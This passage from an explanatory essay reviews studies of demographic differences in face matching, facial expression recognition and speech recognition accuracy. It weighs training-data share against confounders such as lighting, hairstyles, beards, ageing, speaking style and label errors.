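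Chance is a much smaller worry here than with RFW because NIST used about four million genuine pairs of mugshots, including about a million of white men. The larger problem is that nobody outside the companies knew each group's share of the training data. Black people are a minority in the public training sets, and if the same is true of the private ones, the result for them contradicts the ranking claim. But the developers came from many countries, and Chinese and American algorithms may have learned from very different mixtures of people. The result for American Indians fits the ranking claim, assuming that few developers had many photographs of them. So even in the same mugshots, groups with a small share of the training data probably had both the highest and the lowest accuracy.

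Grother and colleagues also doubted that race explained the higher scores for Black people. Faces change with age, and an algorithm is more likely to miss a match between photographs taken many years apart. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the mugshot set introduced that year spans 17 years, so the typical time between photographs could differ substantially between groups.

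Ordinary differences in the time between photos would be enough to make one group look easier to recognise, even if the algorithm treats both groups identically. Suppose an algorithm misses 0.5% of genuine pairs taken less than five years apart and 2% of those taken further apart, in every group. If 80% of group X's pairs are less than five years apart but only 50% of group Y's are, the false non-match rate is 0.80% for X and 1.25% for Y. Police take mugshots at arrests, so a group with shorter intervals between arrests would be in X's position.

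Grother and colleagues said they would report on this later. The same doubt applies to the MORPH study, because Krishnapriya and colleagues did not compare the intervals between photographs in their two groups. This doubt affects the results for missed matches and everything calculated from genuine scores, including d-prime and the ROC curve.

Newer algorithms are much better at matching faces despite ageing. In slides from June 2026, Patrick Grother showed results for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while one from 2024 and one from 2025 found a strong match. Ageing may therefore be a weaker confounder for today's algorithms than it was for those of 2019, although Grother still lists long-term ageing among the few things that cause errors, along with very poor photographs, children's faces and injuries.

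Grother and colleagues found a different order in photographs taken at US border crossings, where missed matches were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean, especially older people. They attributed the change to image quality. Police take mugshots with a setup designed to photograph people of all races well, whereas border officers work quickly and their photographs often don't meet the standards. With high-quality application photographs, error rates were so low that differences between groups were hard to measure.

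Image quality is a plausible explanation for the different rankings, but the groups differed as well as the cameras. Border photographs are labelled with country of birth but not race. Black Americans in mugshots and travellers born in Nigeria or Jamaica are different populations, as are white Americans and NIST's European comparison group. The two rankings therefore do not show the same people scoring well in one setting and badly in the other.

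The two NIST tests show that the ranking depends on more than the algorithm. NIST did not retrain the algorithms between the tests, so each group's share of the training data stayed the same and cannot explain why a group fell from the best position to one of the worst. The cause must be something about the photographs or the people in them.

### NIST's results since 2019

NIST has kept testing, but its current one-to-one table can't settle whether Black Americans still have the fewest missed matches in mugshots, because its figures for missed matches use neither mugshots nor race labels. As of March 2025, NIST measures missed matches by comparing airport immigration photographs with good reference portraits, and sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.001%. For each algorithm, the table lists the lowest and highest false non-match rates among regions of birth,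 the ratio between them, and summary measures such as the Gini coefficient. These columns show how unequal an algorithm's missed matches are, but they don't name the region that does best.

In its notes on the table, NIST attributes missed matches to photography. Poor lighting can underexpose dark-skinned people, too much light can wash out fair-skinned people, and a camera fixed at one height catches very tall or very short people at an angle. NIST mentions under-representation in the training data only as a possible cause of differences in false matches. If that is right, finding which group has the lowest rate of missed matches is not a good test of whether training share matters.

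The one-to-many results, in which an algorithm searches a database for a face, show more specifically which groups are recognised accurately. For each algorithm, NIST gives separate miss rates for men and women born in eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia and East Asia. The searches use good application photographs and a database of about 350,000 people photographed at the border. Groups in that database range from about 10,700 West African women to 94,000 East Asian women. NIST notes that group size can affect the rate of false matches, since more entries give an algorithm more chances to make one. The number of search photographs also varies between groups, but that affects only how precisely NIST can estimate the error rates.

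Such a table doesn't give a single ranking, because the order can differ between algorithms. Grother and colleagues refused on principle to average across algorithms, which they likened to averaging the temperatures of Montreal and Miami. An operator normally uses just one algorithm, and the people it photographs are affected by how that one behaves.

*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September 2026 that new algorithms topped several benchmarks in the latest one-to-one results and that differences between groups persisted. NIST still tests the algorithms as black boxes to protect their developers' intellectual property, so its tables can show that a group does well on a particular algorithm, but not whether that group supplied a large or small share of the training data.

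## Has the same been found in expression and speech recognition?

Both fields have produced similar results, but the evidence is weaker than for face matching. In a 2020 test of expression recognition, African-Americans supplied 7.1% of the images and had the highest score of three racial groups, but their lead could easily have been due to chance. In speech recognition, the group with the smaller share is usually women. Several systems trained on less speech from women than from men still made fewer mistakes with women's speech. But a French system did much worse with women than with men, even though women's share of its training data was almost the same as in a Finnish system that did better with women.

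### African-Americans in RAF-DB

RAF-DB is a collection of photographs from the internet. Annotators labelled each one with one of seven expressions (happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, disgust, anger or neutral) and with the person's race, sex and age group. In *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, Xu, White and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 11,512 of these images and tested it on another 2,876, with a similar mix of groups in both sets. They then repeated the training with augmentation, which adds altered versions of the training images, such as cropped, rotated or mirrored ones.

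| Group | Share of images | Score | Score with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 77.4% | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Asian | 15.5% | 60.0% | 67.8% |
| African-American | 7.1% | 68.1% | 76.3% |

African-Americans were recognised most accurately both times, despite having less than a tenth as many images as Caucasians and less than half as many as Asians. If groups with more images were always recognised more accurately, African-Americans would have come last.

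Xu and colleagues scored each group by mean class-wise accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on the seven expressions. Rare expressions therefore count as much as common ones, and a group cannot score higher merely because more of its test photographs show an easy expression.

RAF-DB would have had this problem. The network trained without augmentation recognised 91.6% of happy faces but 41.1% of disgusted faces and 40.5% of frightened ones, and the African-American test images contain an unusually large proportion of happy faces. The last column below gives the plain accuracy (the fraction of all images classified correctly) that each group would get if the network recognised each expression equally well in every group.

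| Group | Test images | Happy | Fear | Plain accuracy if equally easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 2,225 | 855 (38%) | 61 | 77.34% |
| Asian | 447 | 188 (42%) | 13 | 78.08% |
| African-American | 204 | 98 (48%) | 5 | 79.75% |

Accuracy would appear 2.4 points higher for African-Americans than for Caucasians, even though the network was no better at recognising their expressions. Xu and colleagues averaged over expressions, so this cannot explain the higher accuracy they reported for African-Americans.

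### How much depends on five images

Averaging over the seven expressions also makes a group's score depend heavily on expressions with few test images. If a group has $n_k$ test images of expression $k$, one more correct answer raises its score by $1/(7n_k)$. Only five African-American test images show fear, so each is worth 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for a Caucasian image of fear. African-Americans lead Caucasians by 2.2 points, so Caucasians would have come first if the network had misread one more of those five faces.

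The African-American score is therefore very uncertain. If $p_k$ is the accuracy on expression $k$, the standard error of a group's score is

$$\frac{1}{7}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{7}\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}$$

Based on the network's overall accuracy for each expression, the standard error is 5.3 points for African-Americans, 3.6 for Asians and 1.4 for Caucasians. If the network recognised African-Americans' and Caucasians' expressions equally well, chance would still produce a gap of 2.2 points or more, the size of the African-American lead, about two times in three. The African-American lead over Asians is larger, at 8.1 points, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about 20% of the time. Xu and colleagues warned that their results for small groups, including African-Americans, were likely to be unstable.

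Their other results support this. They also tried a network that receives each person's race, sex and age as extra information, and another that learns to discard such information. On both networks, African-Americans scored about 5 points lower than Caucasians without augmentation, but 1.4 and 1.0 points higher with it. Asians came last on all six networks, but Xu and colleagues used the same test images every time, so a few difficult photographs of Asians could have lowered all six scores.

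Scores change more in smaller groups. When Xu and colleagues added augmentation to the first network, the score for African-American women rose from 61.6% to 87.6%, while the score for African-American men fell from 77.0% to 66.4%. A likelier explanation than the augmentation itself is that the two groups have only five images of fear between them, since it is hard to see why cropping and mirroring the training images would help one group and hurt the other. If either group had just one image of fear, that image would account for 14.3 points of its score.

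Xu and colleagues also trained networks to recognise smiling in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with almost 20,000 test images. The larger groups scored higher on all six networks. On the basic network, women, who made up 61.4% of the test images, scored 93.5% and men 91.8%. A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance in such a large test. The study had no race labels for CelebA, so these results can't show how accurately the networks recognised African-Americans' expressions. However, the reversals in RAF-DB did not recur in this comparison, which used far more data.

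### Later work on expressions

A more recent audit casts further doubt on the idea that networks trained on RAF-DB read expressions on Black faces especially well. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) ran two networks on FairFace, a separate set of photographs with a more even racial mix. One network had been trained on RAF-DB and the other on AffectNet, a larger collection. They sampled faces that the networks had labelled with a negative emotion, such as anger or sadness, and counted how many were in fact smiling. Across both networks, 33% of the sampled people labelled Black were smiling, compared with 23.4% of those labelled White.

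However, this measure also depends on how often each group smiles, so it is not an error rate. Suppose a network gives a negative label to 5% of smiling faces and 60% of truly negative ones in every group. In a group with 600 smiling and 100 negative faces, it labels 30 smiling and 60 negative faces as negative, so a third of its negative labels are on smiling faces. In a group with 400 smiling and 100 negative faces, the fraction is a quarter. Differences in smiling could therefore produce most of the gap that Khan and Stinson found. Their audit gives no support to an advantage for Black faces, without establishing a disadvantage.

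Another weakness of expression tests, which face matching mostly avoids, is that the "correct" answer is an annotator's opinion. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, used software to detect facial muscle movements, such as raised cheeks and lifted corners of the mouth. They checked whether annotators gave the same label to men and women who made the same movements. In many collections of web photographs the annotators did not, especially for happiness and anger. The study included RAF-DB. A network can learn the annotators' stereotypes in training and then be marked correct for repeating them in the test, so a group may score higher because its labels are more predictable.

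*Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor, 2025) compared seven kinds of network on RAF-DB and three other collections. The least biased networks were not always the most accurate. The paper's bias score does not show which group is recognised most accurately. For each measure of fairness, the score uses the worst result among the expressions. Fear and disgust were rare in these collections, so in a small group that result may come from a handful of images, as it would in RAF-DB.

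In *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition*, Fan, Xiao and Washington (2023) changed the training data instead of only measuring the results. They kept most racial groups at equal size and varied one group from no examples to twice as many as each of the others. With CAFE, a small collection of photographs of children posing expressions, they used five children from each of the other groups. As the varied group approached equal size, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose by 27.2 points on average. With AffectNet, they used 3,500 images from each of the other groups, and the score stayed around 55% with no visible trend.

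The CAFE result supports the added-data claim, but the AffectNet result does not. The difference could be due to the amount of data, since a network already trained on thousands of faces from other groups may gain little from more faces of one group. AffectNet also has no race labels, so Fan and colleagues had to estimate them with software, and errors in those estimates could have hidden a real trend.

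A group's overall share may also matter less than which expressions its images show. *Biased Heritage* (2025) deliberately biased expression datasets in different ways and trained networks on them. A link between a group and an expression, such as one group appearing mostly happy, carried over into the networks' predictions more strongly than unequal group sizes did. If that holds for RAF-DB, the fact that almost half of the African-American images show happy faces may matter more than the group's 7.1% share of the total.

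### Women's speech in Finnish and Dutch

Researchers usually score speech recognisers by word error rate (WER), where lower is better. WER is the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken.

Virkkunen, Rouhe and colleagues (2022) collected more than 3,000 hours of speech from 449 speakers in the Finnish parliament for *Finnish Parliament ASR corpus*. To find out whose speech was hardest to recognise, they trained a system on about 100 hours and tested it on most of the rest, with no speaker in both parts. Women supplied 22% of the training utterances, but the system recognised their speech more accurately than men's. The difference persisted across three age groups and across education levels, so the larger number of older men in parliament does not fully explain it.

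The test was very large, but it used only one trained system and one random choice of training speakers. Virkkunen and colleagues added randomly chosen speakers until they had 40,000 short recordings. Speakers averaged about seven hours each, so 100 hours would come from only about 15 people, perhaps three or four of them women. A different choice of speakers could have changed the size of the gap, which they show in a chart without giving the figures.

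The Finnish transcripts could also have favoured some speakers. Parliamentary staff edit them for readability and replace spoken forms with written ones. If a member says "me mennään" (a colloquial form of "we go"), the transcript has the standard "me menemme", and a system that transcribes the spoken words exactly is counted as wrong. If male members speak more colloquially, their WER would be higher even if the system recognised both sexes' speech equally well.

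The Dutch evidence is similar, but women were less outnumbered. In *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021) trained a system on 483 hours of speech from 1,185 women (41% of speakers) and 1,678 men. They tested it on children, teenagers, people over 65 and non-native speakers. Among native speakers in the Netherlands, the word error rate was 24.4% for female speakers and 28.1% for male speakers when they read aloud, and 38.4% and 41.7% when they talked to a machine.

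Feng and colleagues wrote that female speech was recognised more accurately in every group and both styles, but their table has two small exceptions. Boys had a slightly lower WER than girls when talking to a machine, and non-native men had a slightly lower one than non-native women when reading. Results for smaller subgroups are even less reliable. Among children from the south of the Netherlands, the WER for reading was 41.0% for girls and 30.1% for boys, but there were only nine girls and eleven boys. The study also tested only one trained system. Since women made up 41% of the speakers, the ranking claim would imply only a modest male advantage anyway.

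### A French system that did worse with women

Feng and colleagues list four earlier studies that found lower error rates for women and two that found lower error rates for men. One of those two is *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, in which Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019) trained a system on about 100 hours of French radio and television. Women supplied 22.6% of the speaking time. The average word error rate was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men.

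These averages make the typical gap look larger than it was. Garnerin and colleagues calculated a WER for every speaker in every episode and averaged the results, so a guest who said one sentence counted as much as a presenter. A few very poor results can raise such an average. The median WER was 29% for women and 25% for men, a gap of 4 points instead of 8.6.

Whether women or men were recognised more accurately also depended on the kind of speech. In prepared speech, mostly news, women had a slightly lower median WER (18%) than men (21%). In spontaneous speech, mostly debates and entertainment, the medians were 61% for women and 37% for men. Garnerin and colleagues treated the small difference in prepared speech as no difference because it did not meet their strict statistical threshold, which the difference in spontaneous speech easily met.

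The French and Finnish systems both used the Kaldi software toolkit and about 100 hours of training speech, 22 to 23% of it from women. The French training set included 831 women, while the Finnish one probably included only a few. Yet the Finnish system recognised women better than men, and the French system recognised them worse. Women's share of the speech cannot explain this difference, and the number of women would suggest the opposite result. But the languages, speakers and recordings also differ, so the comparison cannot show the cause.

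### Changing women's share of the training speech

ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, varied women's share of the training data. They took Whisper small, a speech recogniser that OpenAI had trained on 680,000 hours of speech, and trained it further on eleven sets of English audiobook recordings. Each set had 2,671 recordings, and women's share rose from 0% in the first set to 100% in the last. They tested every resulting system on the same 33 readers.

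| Women's share of the added training | WER, women | WER, men |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 11.69% | 9.07% |
| 0% | 8.48% | 8.42% |
| 10% | 8.15% | 9.62% |
| 20% | 8.02% | 8.48% |
| 30% | 9.20% | 9.99% |
| 40% | 9.11% | 8.33% |
| 50% | 8.50% | 8.94% |
| 60% | 9.07% | 9.16% |
| 70% | 7.49% | 7.68% |
| 80% | 9.59% | 10.23% |
| 90% | 9.33% | 10.59% |
| 100% | 7.62% | 9.51% |

When women supplied 10% of the recordings, their WER was 1.47 points lower than men's, but the gap nearly disappears at 0% and shrinks to 0.46 points at 20%. Across all eleven sets, the correlation between women's share and women's WER is 0.07, which is practically no relationship. The correlation between women's share and men's WER is 0.36. The added-data claim predicts a positive correlation here, because men's share falls as women's rises, but with only eleven points chance could easily produce one this large.

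ElGhazaly and colleagues report only one training run for each share, and their results suggest that runs vary a great deal. When women's share rose from 70% to 80%, WER rose by 2.1 points for women and almost 2.6 points for men. Extra recordings of women are unlikely to have made women so much harder to recognise, and a change that affects both sexes alike is more likely to come from the run itself. Several runs at each share would show how large this variation is. The gap at 10% is about as large as the changes seen among the other results, and their recommendation to use 60 to 70% women depends heavily on one unusually good run.

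A firmer result in the table is that all eleven training sets lowered women's WER by at least 2.1 points. The set with no women in it lowered it from 11.69% to 8.48%, so training on men's recordings helped women, a case of transfer. Some of the gain may have come from Whisper adapting to audiobooks. "0% women" also describes only the added training, because Whisper had already learned from a huge amount of other speech.

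### Larger and newer speech models

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine speech recognisers, five of which use a large language model to turn sound into text. On Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers, women's WER was equal to men's or up to 12% higher in relative terms. On Fair-Speech, a collection of recordings of US speakers, men's WER was higher on all nine systems. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 6.8% for women and 9.0% for men, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had 3.1% and 6.8%. Each system's training data was the same in both tests, so women's share of it cannot explain why the gap was much larger on Fair-Speech.

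Ginjala and colleagues suggest that Fair-Speech reveals differences in sound that Common Voice hides, because everyone in Fair-Speech read the same sentences. This rules out word choice as the cause of the gap between the sexes. But the men and women may have differed in other ways, such as ethnicity, and Black speakers had the highest WER on every system. On the figures for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, ethnicity could explain the whole gap only if Black speakers provided about two-thirds of the men's speech and no more than a twentieth of the women's. Such an extreme imbalance seems unlikely, though a smaller one could explain part of the gap.

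Other recent comparisons disagree about whether error rates differ between men and women. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026), men had a higher WER than women in every analysis and on every system, but the difference was statistically significant in only some of them. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) covers systems that output individual speech sounds instead of words. Error rates for men and women were similar in three collections, and neither sex did consistently better.

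An earlier study, *A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates* (Rai, Jaiswal and Mukherjee, 2023), found that YouTube's automatic captions and Whisper both did worse with male Indian lecturers than with female ones. The recordings totalled 8,740 hours, but only about 18 of the 332 lecturers were women, so a few unusually clear speakers among them could have made a large difference.

These results help to show which sex is easier to recognise, but they are weak evidence about how accuracy relates to each sex's share of the training data. Outsiders have no access to the training data for the commercial captions. Ginjala and colleagues name differences in training data as a confounder in their comparison. Women made up 5.4% of the Indian lecturers, but these were the test speakers, so the figure doesn't show how much women's speech the systems were trained on.

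### Articulation, speaking style and role

One proposed explanation is that women articulate more clearly or speak closer to the standard language. Garnerin and colleagues describe a 2005 study in which error rates were lower for women in both English and French. The researchers suggested that women spoke in a more standard way, but also that more of the men in the broadcasts were not professional speakers. The second explanation is about who was on the air rather than about women and men in general.

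Feng and colleagues looked for particular sounds that might cause the Dutch gap and found no clear pattern. Men's speech tended to have higher error rates whatever the sound. The men in the test may have articulated less carefully, or the cause may be another difference that affects all sounds, such as voice quality or recording conditions.

Pitch is another possible explanation. ElGhazaly and colleagues thought that more balanced training sets gave lower error rates because they covered a wider range of voices. But their own figures offer little support for this, since the overall word error rate was 8.45% with no women in the added training and 8.72% with equal numbers of women and men.

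Speaking style affects the gap between women and men, but not always in the same direction. Feng and colleagues also tested their Dutch system on news broadcasts, where the WER was 5.5% for women and 5.4% for men, and on telephone conversations, where it was 17.9% for women and 23.2% for men. The gap was larger in conversation, as in the French study, but in women's favour, possibly because the Dutch training data included conversations, whereas the French system was trained only on prepared speech. A small training share might do more harm when the speaking style is absent from the training data. No one has tested this by varying the training share and the speaking styles in the training data separately.

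Garnerin and colleagues offer a related explanation. Their system adjusts to each speaker's voice, and it can do this better for people who talk a lot, such as presenters. They found no significant gap between male and female presenters, and the median WER was 21% for both. Among people who spoke rarely and briefly, the median was 39% for women and 29% for men. On this view, the shortage of women's speech in training put women at a disadvantage, but the adjustment removed that disadvantage for presenters. They proposed checking this by running the system without the adjustment. The Finnish result is some evidence against this explanation, because Virkkunen and colleagues left out the usual inputs for adapting to a speaker and their system still did better with women.

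Speakers' roles can also create a gap between the sexes, even if a system handles men's and women's voices equally well. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) covers recordings of medical consultations in three languages used in India. The median WER was about 50% for doctors and 57% for patients. With the same recogniser, men had a lower WER than women in one language (46.5% against 56.2%) and a higher WER in another (59.8% against 49.9%). If most doctors in a set of recordings are men and most patients are women, men will tend to look easier to recognise, and the reverse mix will favour women.

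## Can the test photographs explain a higher score?

The test photographs can partly explain a higher score in some cases. A group can score higher in a face-matching test because its photographs are better lit, show more of the face or come in easier pairs, regardless of what the network learned in training. In MORPH, the mugshot collection, lighting may account for about half of African-American women's lead over Caucasian women in genuine scores. It does not account for the larger d-prime of African-American men. Results on RFW are harder to judge because outside researchers don't know exactly how its makers picked the pairs.

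A test can be unfair even when each group has the same number of people and photographs. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, drew random subsets of 50, 100 and 200 people from each of eight groups, with 15 to 25 photographs per person, and the score distributions hardly changed. A larger sample makes an error rate more precise but doesn't raise or lower it. The proportion of difficult photographs does affect the error rate, and it was not controlled in three "balanced" collections that Wu and Bowyer examined. Face brightness in those collections ranged from below 10 to above 220 on a scale of 0 to 255.

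### Brightness

The effect of brightness on a score depends on both of the photographs being compared. Very dark or washed-out skin shows little detail. When photographs of two strangers are both overexposed, they lose some of the features that would tell the two people apart, so the impostor score rises. If one photograph is dark and the other bright, impostor scores fall, but genuine scores fall further.

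In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) measured the average brightness of the skin on the upper face, excluding the eyes, eyebrows and nose, in each of 127,319 MORPH photographs. They then sorted the photographs into five brightness ranges, with 70% in the middle range. They set ArcFace's threshold to give Caucasian men a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01% and applied that threshold to everyone.

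| Brightness of the two photographs | FMR, Caucasian men | FMR, African-American men |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the middle range | 0.0096% | 0.0374% |
| Both very dark | too few pairs | 0.0462% |
| Both very bright | 0.0255% | too few pairs |
| One dark, one bright | 0.0052% | 0.0168% |

The best results came from brightness values between 160 and 205. About 62% of the photographs of Caucasian men fell in that range, compared with 24% of those of African-American men. However, the table suggests that poor lighting does not cause the extra false matches among African-American men. When both photographs are in the middle range, their false match rate is 3.9 times that of Caucasian men. Across all brightness categories, weighted by number of pairs, the average rates are about 0.036% for African-American men and 0.010% for Caucasian men, a ratio of 3.6. Controlling for brightness therefore makes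 the gap slightly larger. Pairs of dark photographs raise the overall rate, but pairs with unequal brightness lower it by several times as much.

Lighting doesn't explain the larger d-prime of African-American men either. When both photographs had a brightness between 160 and 200, d-prime was 10.02 for African-American men and 9.20 for Caucasian men. Among women, Caucasians had the higher d-prime, at 8.59 compared with 8.42 for African-Americans. The men's result is one of the better-supported reversals because it remained after a check on the photographs that might well have removed it.

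The gap in genuine scores, however, shrank when *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) controlled for brightness. The study looked only at women in MORPH, using a newer ArcFace network. The average genuine score was about 0.76 for African-American women and 0.72 for Caucasian women. The study used d-prime in an unusual way, to measure the distance between the two groups' genuine scores, so zero means no gap. D-prime was initially about 0.52, and it fell by 46.8% when the comparison kept only the 1,000 pairs from each group whose two photographs were most alike in brightness. Keeping only pairs with a good spread of light and dark in both faces reduced it by as much as 57.6%.

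Caucasian women's scores rose more than African-American women's in these subsets, largely because overexposure had been lowering them. In 2,197 of the 10,941 photographs of Caucasian women, at least a quarter of the skin was close to pure white. So part of the African-American lead came from a camera setup that was poorly suited to lighter skin. The size of that part is less certain because Pangelinan and colleagues matched on brightness alone. Two mugshots with nearly identical lighting may also have been taken closer together in time, in which case selecting such pairs would have reduced the effect of ageing as well as that of bad lighting.

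Brightness in a photograph is not the same as skin colour. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* describes two experiments on skin tone among African-American men in MORPH. In the first, researchers compared skin tones in impostor pairs that scored high enough to cause false matches with those in pairs from the middle of the distribution. If darker skin caused false matches, it should have been more common in the high-scoring pairs, but the two sets of ratings were nearly the same. In the second, they corrected the colours first, using the standard grey background, and again found no clear difference. Before correction, software had placed most photographs of one African-American subject among the three lightest of six skin types. After correction, most fell between the third and fifth.

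### Hairstyles and beards

Hair covers part of the face, and a beard changes its outline. When two photographs differ in hair or beard, their similarity score tends to fall, whether or not they show the same person. A group will therefore have fewer false matches if its members differ a lot from one another in hair and beards, and more missed matches if they often change their own appearance.

Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, in *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*, asked how much of the gap between women and men this explains. Women usually have higher impostor scores and lower genuine scores than men. The researchers removed every photograph of a bald or bearded person. For each remaining photograph of a woman, they looked for a photograph of a man in which hair covered almost the same area, and kept the pair if the overlap was at least 80% of the combined area.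 The table gives the distance between women's and men's scores, in d-prime units, for ArcFace on MORPH.

| Group | Scores | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American | Impostor | 0.509 | 0.129 |
| African-American | Genuine | 0.283 | 0.003 |
| Caucasian | Impostor | 0.246 | 0.185 |
| Caucasian | Genuine | 0.208 | 0.004 |

The genuine gaps seem to vanish, but this result is weaker than the one for impostor scores. The matched African-American set had 2,127 photographs of 1,564 women, which means few women appeared more than once, and Bhatta and colleagues warned that the genuine figures may be unreliable. They also drew 1,000 random subsets of the same size to test whether chance could explain the changes. For African-Americans' impostor scores, the random gaps averaged 0.503 with a standard deviation of 0.019, so the matched gap of 0.129 was about twenty standard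 deviations away. For their genuine scores, the matched gap was only two standard deviations from the random average, and for Caucasians it was less than two on both kinds of score. Bhatta and colleagues counted anything beyond one standard deviation as very unlikely to be chance, which is too lenient, since about a third of random subsets would normally fall that far from the average.

Still, the gaps also shrank with a second network and on a second collection of photographs, so hair probably explains much of the difference in false matches. Women are the smaller group in many training sets and usually score lower, but this doesn't support the ranking claim if hair in the test photographs causes the lower scores.

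Software that detects beards can also produce a false explanation for why African-American men have more false matches. It found facial hair in 70% of the MORPH photographs of Caucasian men and 90% of those of African-American men. On those figures, 42% of random pairs of Caucasian men would combine a bearded and a clean-shaven face, compared with only 18% of random pairs of African-American men. Mixed pairs get lower scores, so African-American men would have more false matches.

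But when Bhatta and colleagues checked 100 clean-shaven photographs from each group by eye, they found that the software had classified 81 of the Caucasian photographs correctly and only 32 of the African-American ones. Correcting for those error rates gives facial hair in roughly 64% of photographs of Caucasian men and 70% of photographs of African-American men. Mixed pairs then make up about 46% and 42% of pairs, which removes most of the explanation.

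Beards may matter more in comparisons with Asian men. *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning* (2023) found that over 75% of the photographs of Asian men showed a clean-shaven face and under 6% showed a beard from one side of the face to the other. Differences in beard area lowered genuine scores more than impostor scores. A recognition system should therefore miss fewer matches in a group of mostly clean-shaven men, for a reason unrelated to the group's share of the training data. However, the same beard area produced different trends in different groups.

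The hairstyle result also held only partly for photographs from the web. Wu and Bowyer built a test set from VGGFace2 and matched women and men on the visible area of the face. The gap in genuine scores shrank by about 24% on average, and by 45% for Asians, but it grew slightly for Indians. The gap in impostor scores shrank for Black people and grew for Indian and White people. When they also removed bearded men, ArcFace's genuine gap for Black people rose to 0.68, from 0.31 before any matching. Bhatta and colleagues had cautioned that hair might matter less, or differently, outside controlled photographs.

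### Pose, age and wrong identities

Turning the face to the side hides features that a frontal photograph shows, which mostly lowers genuine scores. This is a serious problem in web photographs but a small one in mugshots. Bhatta and colleagues cite an earlier MORPH study that matched women and men on pose, expression, make-up and hair over the forehead, both separately and together. Accuracy still differed between women and men. Wu and Bowyer kept only web photographs within 20 degrees of frontal, but they did not measure how much of any gap this removed.

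Age can affect either kind of score. Genuine scores fall as the time between two photographs of one person grows, as with the mugshots discussed earlier. The age of the people tested can also change which group has more false matches. *Exploring Causes* cites a 2019 study in which African-American men had a higher FMR than Caucasian men among those under 40, but a lower one among those 40 and over. The same algorithm could therefore produce opposite rankings of the same groups on two test sets with different age ranges.

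Some photographs carry the wrong name. If a "genuine" pair shows two different people, a system that correctly tells them apart is marked wrong. Wu and Bowyer took 200 random people from VGGFace2 and found a small second peak among the genuine scores, where impostor scores normally lie. Cleaning the labels reduced this peak. When Kolla and Savadamuthu tested their MS1MV3 network on RFW, it judged 34 more Indian pairs than African pairs correctly. Wrong names on an extra 1% or so of the African part's genuine pairs could account for the whole difference. Nobody has shown that the African part has more of these errors, but the difference is small enough that someone should check.

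### How Racial Faces in the Wild was built

Wang and colleagues took RFW's photographs from MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrity photographs from the web. Microsoft has since withdrawn it over privacy violations, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). MS1MV3 comes from the same collection, so the training and test data are more likely to overlap, as discussed earlier. *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* describes a network trained on MS-Celeb-1M as one that "knows RFW well".

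The race labels in RFW are based on nationality for some groups and appearance for others. Wang and colleagues selected Asians and Indians by the nationality listed in Freebase, an online database. For Caucasians and Africans, they used Face++ software to estimate race from each photograph. They kept a person only if the software gave the same answer for most of that person's photographs, and they checked some uncertain cases by eye.

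This could make the test harder for some groups than for others. A person whose appearance varies a lot between photographs, for instance because of lighting, is more likely to get inconsistent estimates and be dropped. That would remove some difficult genuine pairs from the Caucasian and African parts but not from the Asian and Indian ones. If so, the labelling favoured African faces over Indian faces, so it can't explain why Indian faces scored higher.

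RFW's race labels are imperfect. Idiap's *Coverage for src/bob/bio/face/database/rfw.py* (2024), a page of code from a Swiss research institute, lists twelve people, out of more than 11,000, who appear in RFW under two different races. *VariFace* (2024) used CLIP, a general-purpose image model, to classify faces by race, and the results matched RFW's labels for 97.1% of Caucasian faces and 83.2% of Indian faces. This gap could mean that RFW's Indian labels contain more errors or that CLIP is worse at identifying which faces are Indian. A different way of using CLIP brought the two figures to 89.4% and 89.2%, which suggests that much of the difference came from CLIP.

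Yucer, Tektas and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes*, had an annotator label faces by visible traits such as skin type, eyelids, nose and hair instead of race. They tested pairs of people who shared a trait. With a network trained on VGGFace2, accuracy was 93.77% for the darkest of six skin types, 89.90% for the fourth and 88.27% for people with a monolid eye (an upper eyelid without a visible crease). Accuracy was higher for the darkest skin type than for the third and fourth, so it did not simply fall as skin got darker. One person labelled every face, spending 10 to 20 seconds on each, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

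Wang and colleagues, again using Face++, reported that pose, age and gender had similar distributions in all four parts. The gender finding conflicts with Kolla and Savadamuthu's estimate that women make up under 2% of the African part and about a quarter of the Indian part.

### What hard pairs do to a comparison

Wang and colleagues picked RFW's difficult pairs by cosine similarity, but *Score Normalization* notes that the exact method for choosing the impostor pairs is unknown. This matters because different methods distort the comparison in different ways.

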